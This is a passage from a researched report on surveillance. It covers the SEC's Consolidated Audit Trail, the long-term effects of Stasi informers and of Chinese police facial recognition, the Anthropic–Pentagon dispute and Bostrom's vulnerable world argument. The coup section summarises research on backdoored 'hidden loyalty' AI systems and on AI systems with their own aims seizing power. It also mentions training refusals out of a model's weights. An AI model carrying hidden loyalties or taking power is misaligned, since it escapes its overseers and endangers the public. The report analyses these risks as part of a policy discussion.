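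| Estimate or budget | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate in 2016 | 55.8 |
| First budget for 2025 | 248 |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | 228 |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | 188 |
| Budget for 2026 | 156 |

Much of the rise in cost came from the amount of data. The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion, more than ten times as many. At that volume, the first 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million records, compared with the $3.80 the SEC had expected under the original plan.

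Options account for much of this growth. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, quote prices for thousands of options. They update these quotes whenever the underlying share price moves, and most quotes never lead to a trade. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The first large saving came in December 2024, when the SEC relaxed the rules for processing, searching and storing those quotes, and let the operator move raw data to cheaper storage after 15 days. A later Federal Register notice projected first-year savings of about $30 million, up from an original estimate of $20 million. In September 2025 the SEC also relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the requirements for reprocessing late reports, searching the data and retaining it.

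The exchanges and FINRA own the database through a company called CAT LLC. In December 2025 the company proposed saving a further $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The SEC approved more cost-saving changes in March 2026, including a spending cap.

Most of these savings came from giving up speed or detail. Either regulators had ordered more than they needed, or they now accept slower or less detailed data because the full version costs too much. The published budgets don't show which, because they don't measure the value of the lost detail.

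### The dispute over who pays

The exchanges and FINRA set the budget, but under a funding order that the SEC approved in 2023, brokers could end up paying all of it. The order divided the cost between brokers and the organizations that set the budget, and it let the exchanges pass their share on to their members, who are brokers. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued together, arguing that the SEC had not justified this arrangement.

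On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit (2025), struck the order down. It found the order "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably justified. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis, according to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*

The ruling left the database itself intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) points out. The court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time to respond, and CAT LLC's *CAT Alert 2025-03* (2025) told brokers that they would still be billed in the meantime. The exchanges and FINRA later used reserves collected under the old order to keep the system running.

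In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the cost equally among the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers acting for buyers, and the brokers acting for sellers. On a budget of $156 million, each third is $52 million. The exchanges can't add a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers, though they can try to recover it by raising other fees. Brokers can't be billed after March 2028. The association and Citadel have challenged this order too, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their challenge.

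### The constitutional challenge

A group of investors filed a class action, *Davidson v. Atkins*, in a federal court in Texas in April 2024 to stop the data collection altogether. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026), a legal campaign group, argue that the SEC is collecting every American investor's trades without suspicion and without clear authority from Congress. They say this raises serious concerns under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and under the Fifth.

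The Dutch data protection authority objected to the banks' joint monitoring on similar grounds, but US law gives that argument less support. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by the bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone location history, even though the phone company holds it. The investors' chances may depend on whether a judge thinks a full trading history is more like bank records or phone location history.

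The SEC says the Securities Exchange Act gives it the authority to order the database and that it takes concerns about government surveillance seriously. In October 2024 the judge refused to halt data collection while the case continued, saying a halt would cause chaos and disruption (Law360). In June 2025 the SEC asked for a pause in the case because changes to the database might make it unnecessary (Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*). The court later extended the pause to 15 July 2026.

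### What regulators can trace without names

The SEC removed personal details from the database in stages.

| Date | Details the database no longer had to collect |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, along with identifying details of companies and authorised traders |

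The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the last step, made the earlier exemptions permanent. It also requires CAT LLC to have the stored customer data deleted, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*. Dropping names, addresses and birth dates increased privacy, and the operator also expected it to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

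The customer code remains, so an investigator can still follow one person's orders across every broker and exchange, and then ask a broker who the person is. Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information* describes this as a return to a "request-response" system. Under the blue-sheet system, brokers have ten business days to answer.

This is close to Chan and colleagues' rule of least access, and the broker has a record of each request for a name. A ten-day delay matters little in a fraud investigation that takes months, but it could matter if someone were moving money abroad.

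The code does not make people anonymous, however. US company directors must publish trades in their own company's shares, including the date, price and number of shares. If a director reports selling 4,317 shares at $62.15 on a Tuesday, a user of the database could search for that sale, find the director's code and see all their other trades, without asking a broker for anything. A colleague who mentions what they bought that morning gives a user nearly as much information to search with.

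The American Securities Association therefore wants the SEC to abolish the code for individual investors. That would make it much harder to detect the spoofer in the earlier example, who used two brokers. A compromise might be to give each customer a new code every few months. A match would then reveal only part of a person's history, but investigators would have trouble following slow schemes.

### Leaks and theft

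In July 2026 the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, released findings about a leak from another of the agency's systems (Randall, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, 2026). An SEC employee, since retired, had opened the enforcement division's case files from home without permission. She let her adult son look at details of a live investigation while she was out of the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and later sent other people more pictures, one showing the contact details of an SEC employee working on the case. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

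Although the leak did not involve the CAT, the American Securities Association cited it as evidence that the database would eventually be breached, because thousands of people have access. The system must support at least 3,000 users at once.

The association's concern about the number of people with access is reasonable. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent. Most misuse would probably be minor, like the screenshot. But a search of the CAT could reveal far more than one case file does, including a fund's trading strategy or a neighbour's investments.

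Training does not reliably prevent this. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that an enforcement lawyer had sent more than 500 emails containing non-public information to and from his personal account over four years, including some that identified whistleblowers. He had taken more than a dozen training courses, and colleagues had counselled him about the rules at least five times.

Outsiders are a threat too. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and obtained unpublished results, which traders used to make money. The CAT would be a more valuable target because it shows how large funds build up their positions, and a thief who understood a fund's habits could buy shortly before it did.

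The SEC says the database has strong protections, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, limits on user permissions, and activity logs. These should stop many outsiders and help identify an insider after a breach. They protect data less once a user has downloaded it to another organisation's computers, where the exchanges' own security policies need only be "comparable" to those of the central system. In October 2020 the SEC proposed stricter security rules that would also have reduced the sensitive information collected, but it withdrew them in June 2025, according to *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (LexBlog, 2025) and *SEC Withdraws 14 Rulemaking Proposals* (Lofchie).

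Removing names was probably the better protection, since nobody can steal details that the database does not hold.

### Whether function creep has happened

Function creep usually happens through decisions that look reasonable at the time, and it can happen without any unauthorised searches. An agency has a new problem, and using existing data is cheaper than collecting more. Critics of the CAT fear that a database built to police markets could become a tool for watching individuals.

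There is little sign of this in the published record so far. The rules still limit the data to market surveillance and regulation, and forbid its use by private litigants or for commercial purposes. The exception is that an exchange may make commercial use of the raw data it reported itself. The SEC has also reduced the personal information in the database, the opposite of what the Dutch authority expected to happen to pooled bank data.

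Some proposals would put the database to new uses. A US trader who buys or sells 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader, and brokers must watch for customers who fail to do so. But someone who trades $12 million through each of two brokers crosses the threshold without either broker knowing. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, suggested that the SEC could use the customer code to find such people itself. This would be a new search, but hardly function creep, because the SEC said in 2016 that it expected the database to supply data on large traders.

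That example also shows why outsiders would struggle to detect function creep. "Regulatory purposes" is so broad that many searches would fit it. In its April 2026 release, the SEC asked whether it should publish the number of users and the purposes of their searches. It also asked how to prevent an official from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and whether the growing use of AI changes the answer. AI could make misuse easier by searching millions of trading histories for patterns that human analysts wouldn't have time to look for. The SEC also raised the possibility of using AI to check the access logs for suspicious searches.

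### From 29 owners to one

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database from the exchanges and FINRA, which are now jointly responsible for it. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a company it chose. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's annual budget (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

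Control of the database is now shared unevenly among 29 exchanges and associations. Each has one vote on the committee that runs it, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes at the time. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, which was then 18 votes, so the four groups could outvote everybody else. Brokers have seats on an advisory committee but no vote.

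In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, blames this structure for overspending and "insular decision making." The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* also links the funding model to cost overruns. Under the new proposal, the agency that decides what to collect would have to ask Congress for the money every year. Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA, which share control now, also support funding by Congress. Their support is some evidence that the present system is not working, though the exchanges would also save money if Congress paid.

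Accountability for money would therefore probably improve. The effect on power is less clear. The SEC wrote the rule that created the database and can already search all of it, so the proposal would let its staff see little that they can't see now. The exchanges' ownership of the database was never much protection against misuse by the SEC, because the exchanges don't decide what SEC staff may investigate.

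The SEC would gain more control over everyone else's access. Exchanges have a legal duty to police their own markets and use the database to do so. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access, according to Legis1, and in April the SEC raised the possibility of charging exchanges for a licence. If fewer exchanges could search the data, fewer people could leak it, but there would also be fewer independent investigators to notice something the SEC had missed or preferred to ignore.

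Having a single owner also creates a single point of failure, because if Congress cut the SEC's budget, the database could suffer along with the rest of the agency. In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would assess whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026). SIFMA has suggested that the FINRA subsidiary could keep operating the system, which would avoid rebuilding it.

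Congress can question a budget more easily than an individual search. To check how officials use the data, someone outside the SEC would need to see the access logs and sample the searches, much as the court-appointed monitor can inspect RealPage's records. In its April release, the SEC asked what kind of audit could establish whether regulators had used the data properly, and whether an advisory committee on the database should include privacy and civil liberties advocates. Either measure would be possible with 29 owners or one, but the case for an outside auditor is stronger with one, because no other owner could object.

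## State surveillance in East Germany and China, and what AI changes

East Germany's secret police and China's local police used surveillance to watch individuals from the start, whereas a trading database might only later be used that way. Economists have found that East Germans who had lived among more informers trusted strangers less and earned less for years after the regime fell. They have also found that Chinese police who had bought more facial-recognition AI faced less unrest in conditions that usually provoke it.

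East Germany and China both needed many people to carry out surveillance. AI may remove that need, and with it the chance that some of those people will refuse. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested what happens when a company, rather than individual workers, refuses.

### Informers in East Germany

In the 1980s the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one in 75 East Germans. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The state used these reports to arrest people and to deny them promotions or university places, and it often punished their relatives.

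In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) estimated how East German state surveillance affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019).

A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to counties that already differed from the rest. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more.

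Lichter and colleagues got around this by comparing people who had lived in neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East German districts had no power to make laws and only carried out orders from Berlin, but each district's Stasi office decided how closely to watch its territory. The neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws but could have quite different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that the comparison would reflect the district office's habits and not something peculiar to the county.

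Suppose two neighbouring counties have 50,000 people each. One has 150 informers and the other has 220. The gap is 0.14 per cent of the population, which is one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differed. The study's estimates imply the following differences for people from the county with more informers.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of the extra informers |
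|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

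The survey behind these figures followed people from 1990 to 2010 and classified them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. Interest in politics was lower from the start, while the effects on income and unemployment did not appear until the mid-1990s. This timing fits the idea that lost trust later harmed people's working lives, but doesn't prove it. The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

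### What the border comparison can establish

The study gives good evidence that additional informers caused lasting harm. Neighbouring counties that later had different numbers of informers were similar in voter turnout, unemployment and religion in the 1920s and 1930s. Taking political arrests into account barely changed the results, so the arrests alone probably don't explain them.

The size of the harm is less certain, and the loss of income could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent. The findings also depend heavily on the border method, because three of the eight main results changed sign when the researchers moved from raw correlations to comparing neighbours. Such changes would be expected if the raw correlations were misleading, but they leave a reader who doubts the method with little other evidence. The effect on self-employment also fell just short of statistical significance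 in two stricter tests.

The study also can't show how East Germans would have fared with no surveillance at all, because even the least watched county had some informers. The average county had about 2.7 standard deviations' worth of informers, so multiplying €84 by 2.7 would suggest a total loss of about €230 a month, but the data don't show whether the same effect holds below the least watched county's level.

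The study also measures the combined effect of everything that came with informers. Someone who lost a promotion because of a friend's report had been watched, punished and betrayed, and the estimates can't separate the effects of each.

### Facial recognition in China

China's local police have bought software that identifies people from camera images. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether police buy the software in response to unrest and whether it works. The study combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts.

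Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for the technology rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues looked only at unrest that they could predict partly from local weather, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The higher figure is uncertain because the method divides the data at random, and the median across 100 different divisions was 0.24.

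It is harder to tell whether the software reduces unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a city with a lot of AI might have many protests even if the AI works. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether the kinds of weather that usually bring unrest brought less of it where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut this weather-related unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

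In average weather, extra AI barely changed the amount of unrest. The software seems to have limited outbreaks rather than made cities calmer in general, and the estimate of a quarter is only just statistically significant. The data also can't show whether police found the organisers, or people stayed at home because they expected a camera to recognise them, or something else happened.

The count of incidents comes from news reports, so censorship could distort it. Beraja and colleagues reply that China's censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

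The suppliers gained too. After a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted products by customer was right only 72 per cent of the time. These companies were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of the government. Surveillance contracts therefore give companies a reason to want more surveillance and help them sell it abroad.

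### Fewer people who could refuse

The Stasi depended on some 227,000 people, any of whom could do the job badly or warn a target. In practice this was a weak check on the Stasi, because it chose whom to approach, generally turned volunteers away and very rarely had to force anyone to inform. Some informers believed in the cause and others wanted help with their careers.

AI can let a state carry out the same surveillance with fewer people. Beraja and colleagues found that local police in China hired fewer staff in the year after they bought facial recognition, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs instead of patrols. Language models also make it cheap to analyse what people say. The Stasi tapped about two million telephone conversations. At the 2024 price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio, a model could summarise that many short transcripts for about $1,000.

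A leak like the one at the SEC is a failure when the monitor is doing its job, but it may be the only safeguard when the monitor is breaking the law. Suppose each person working on a secret, illegal surveillance programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. The chance of exposure within a year is 63 per cent with 1,000 staff, compared with 1 per cent with 10 staff and an AI system.

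In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend this argument from surveillance to the seizure of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could replace those people, a small group or even one person could seize power without their consent. The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen in established democracies.

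They identify three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A minister who wanted a list of opposition organisers would no longer have to ask an analyst who might call a journalist.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which would work normally for the government or army that used it until the moment came.
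- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack while everyone else had weaker ones.

Wiblin (2025), summarizing his interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways such a coup might happen. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances step by step. Surveillance of opponents would probably matter most in the third case.

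### Objections to the coup argument

This is a forecast, and no study has measured it. The fall in Chinese police hiring supports one step of it, that AI can replace some of the staff a state uses for control. But a state that needs fewer patrol officers still needs some police, as well as people to hold buildings, guard prisoners and keep data centres running. Until machines can do those jobs, the people who do them can refuse.

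The argument also depends on the plotters having much better AI than anyone else. If courts, opposition parties and rival companies had similar systems, they could use them to detect and resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. They also want developers to enforce rules against misuse and audit systems for hidden loyalties. But sharing a system that is good at cyberattacks also increases the number of people who could misuse it.

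People also disagree about whether the plotters could stay in control. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one participant argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and the plotter could not easily use them to keep the AI in check. AI systems with aims of their own could then take power themselves. This risk gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, but it offers everyone else little protection.

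### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

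Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the early events from the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses. |
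| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk. |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules one of the department's two designations of Anthropic unlawful. |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one. |
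| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A shipbuilder whose engineers write code with Claude, for instance, would have to use another tool for navy projects. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

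### The case for each side

The department argues that a supplier should not be able to decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this argument for the majority in Washington. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Unlike a typical weapon, a model can change after delivery because its developer can retrain it.

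Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

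The California judge, Rita Lin, had found that the department illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also wrote that the military should have wide latitude in choosing suppliers, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). The two courts considered different legal designations, so the Washington ruling still lets the department exclude Claude.

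As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

"Any lawful use" limits surveillance only as much as the law does. The *Miller* ruling, for example, leaves bank records without Fourth Amendment protection, and an AI system that combined many of them could reveal far more about a person than any single record. Anthropic's limit would have applied even where no law forbade the surveillance.

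### Who can still refuse

The dispute shows that a company can refuse and survive, at least so far, but also that one refusal may achieve little. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The refusal would have mattered much more if no other company had a capable model, but Anthropic would then have had a worrying amount of power over the military.

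Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several suppliers has a similar drawback. It protects a government against one supplier's hidden loyalties, but also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects to mass surveillance. A limit that applied to every supplier, such as a law passed by Congress, would not have this weakness.

Developers can also train an AI system to refuse. A model trained not to compile lists of protesters would refuse every official who asked, and no official could pressure it by threatening to fire it. But the developer decides what the model refuses, so Katsas's worry applies directly. The same control over training that lets a company build in a refusal would also let it build in a secret loyalty. And anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can try to train the refusal out.

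Staff may therefore remain the most useful check inside the monitor because an official cannot retrain them, although they were a weak check in East Germany. They need somewhere to take an objection and enough access to know what the AI is doing. If a system searches a million records overnight and an employee sees only a list of 20 names in the morning, the employee can't tell whether the system looked for fraudsters or for government critics.

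### From police states to a monitor of markets or AI agents

Little of the East German evidence applies to a monitor that counts packs of medicine. The monitor would track companies' orders rather than people's friendships, and it could not keep anyone out of university. A pharmacy chain might resent it, but the study gives no reason to expect the chain's customers to lose trust in strangers.

Monitoring personal AI agents would more closely resemble the Stasi's use of informers. The Stasi valued informers because people confided in them, and people may also confide in an agent that reads their email and plans their week. If the agent's logs went to the state, it would serve much the same function as an informer and retain more. People who knew this might stop asking their agents about an illness or a political meeting. Neither study measured such a reaction to software, so we can only guess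 at its size. The effect on trust between people might also differ, because East Germans had reason to suspect one another, whereas users would have reason to suspect the agent or the government behind it.

The Chinese study suggests that the effect of surveillance on unrest depends heavily on who controls it. Facial recognition bought by bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. A market monitor run by a medicines regulator would probably not suppress protest either, so long as the police could not use it. But local officials in China bought surveillance when they faced unrest, and a government under similar pressure might repurpose an existing monitor if that were cheaper than buying a new one. The temptation would be greatest with agents' logs, which could show who was organising a protest, and least with totals of medicine orders.

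The designers of a monitor can leave people some power to refuse even if AI does most of the work. In the secret-sharing scheme for the six pharmacy chains, any one of the three organisations that hold the shares could block an official who wanted to single out one chain.

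## Bostrom's argument that universal surveillance could be worth its risks

East Germany's surveillance did lasting damage, but watching everyone might still do more good than harm if it prevented something far worse. In the best-known argument for this, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a future invention might let a few people devastate civilisation, and that only continuous surveillance of everybody could reliably stop them. He offered this as one consideration and did not judge whether it outweighs the dangers.

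### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

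Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

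The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

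- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

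Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can devastate civilisation | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain from using devastating force | A nuclear first strike that disarms the other side |
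| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than scientists expect |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people who use it in good faith cause a disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 2b is the closest to emergent harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people.

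The pharmacy shortage has the same structure on a much smaller scale, except that the pharmacy agents could not see the shortage they were causing. Bostrom's polluters may know what their emissions do but lack a reason to stop.

### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance

Bostrom considers other defences first. Stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself, though he favours avoiding some dangerous lines of research. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of such people helps less than it seems, because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a new weapon would take one attacker or thousands. He estimates that halving their number might cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

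The remaining option is to catch attackers while they prepare, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. For Type 2a, where the danger comes from states, his remedy is stronger global governance, because a state that watches its own citizens closely may still start a war.

For type 2b, Bostrom thinks extra surveillance is usually unnecessary. Dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and a few polluters who escape punishment do little harm. He makes an exception for cases such as a mob that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join.

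### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a system he calls the high-tech panopticon, after an old prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a device around the neck that has cameras and microphones and a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". AI software interprets the video and sound in real time. If the wearer seems to be doing something suspicious, a human officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them.

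Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the population of 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly above at market exchange rates. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires, so the cost has probably dropped since Bostrom's calculation.

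Bostrom adds that the panopticon might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That saving would require the police to use it against crimes like burglary as well as plots to destroy cities. If it was justified as a way to prevent catastrophe, using it for ordinary crime would be function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a universal surveillance system after someone discovers a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Building the system would take years, and governments might have only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

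Bostrom concedes that universal surveillance would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made system that a later government could use for repression. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who felt they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. A world government could be worse still, because if one faction captured it, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently. But Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis.

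### Comparing the harm prevented with the harm risked

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to follow. Monitoring pays if

p × d × H > C + q × M

Here p is the yearly chance of the harm, H is its size, and d is the share of it that the monitor would prevent. C is the monitor's yearly running cost, q is the yearly chance that having the monitor leads to serious abuse, and M is the size of that abuse.

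Suppose the abuse would be as bad as the harm, so that H equals M. If p is 0.1 per cent, d is one half and C is small enough to ignore, monitoring is worthwhile only if q is below 0.05 per cent a year. That is an average of one serious abuse every 2,000 years, or about a 5 per cent chance of one over a century.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore C depends on the disaster. Losing half of world GDP for ten years amounts to losing five years' output. With the same p and d, preventing that loss is worth 0.25 per cent of GDP a year, much less than the 1 per cent the panopticon costs, even if nobody abuses it. But if the disaster would kill 15 per cent of eight billion people, the panopticon would save an average of 600,000 lives a year at roughly $1.9 million each, which many governments would consider good value.

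Nobody knows p, the risk of catastrophe per invention. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, estimates that people have drawn up to a billion balls from the urn without disaster. That record would be unsurprising even if a billion draws carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that rate, the three billion inventions a year that he thinks possible in two centuries would leave a 12 per cent chance of surviving a single year. The true risk per invention could also be thousands of times lower, or zero.

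### How reliable the monitor would have to be

Even a value of one half for d would be extremely hard to reach against the worst type 1 technologies. Suppose there are 8,000 attackers, any one of whom could devastate civilisation, and the monitor has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each. It would miss about eight on average, and would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of stopping them all. For an even chance of stopping them all, its chance of stopping each one would have to be more than 99.99 per cent. If each attacker could destroy only one city, eight misses would be terrible, but civilisation would probably survive. The panopticon is therefore better suited to the bomb made from glass and metal than to a virus that one person could release to kill billions.

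Software trained to recognise known weapons might also overlook a new one, and a country that refused to join would leave a gap. Bostrom accepts the second point. He thinks the rest of the world could not tolerate even one state without adequate controls against a threat like the virus, however well that state governed itself otherwise.

If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce eight million false alarms a day worldwide. At ten minutes per alarm, about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, fewer people than the Stasi used to watch East Germany. But the average person would be wrongly flagged about once every three years.

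Innocent people could face much worse than a few questions. Bostrom expects that after the loss of several great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He suggests that governments might instead require only people on a list of suspects to wear the tags, which would be less cruel but would miss anyone not on the list.

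### If the abuse cannot be undone

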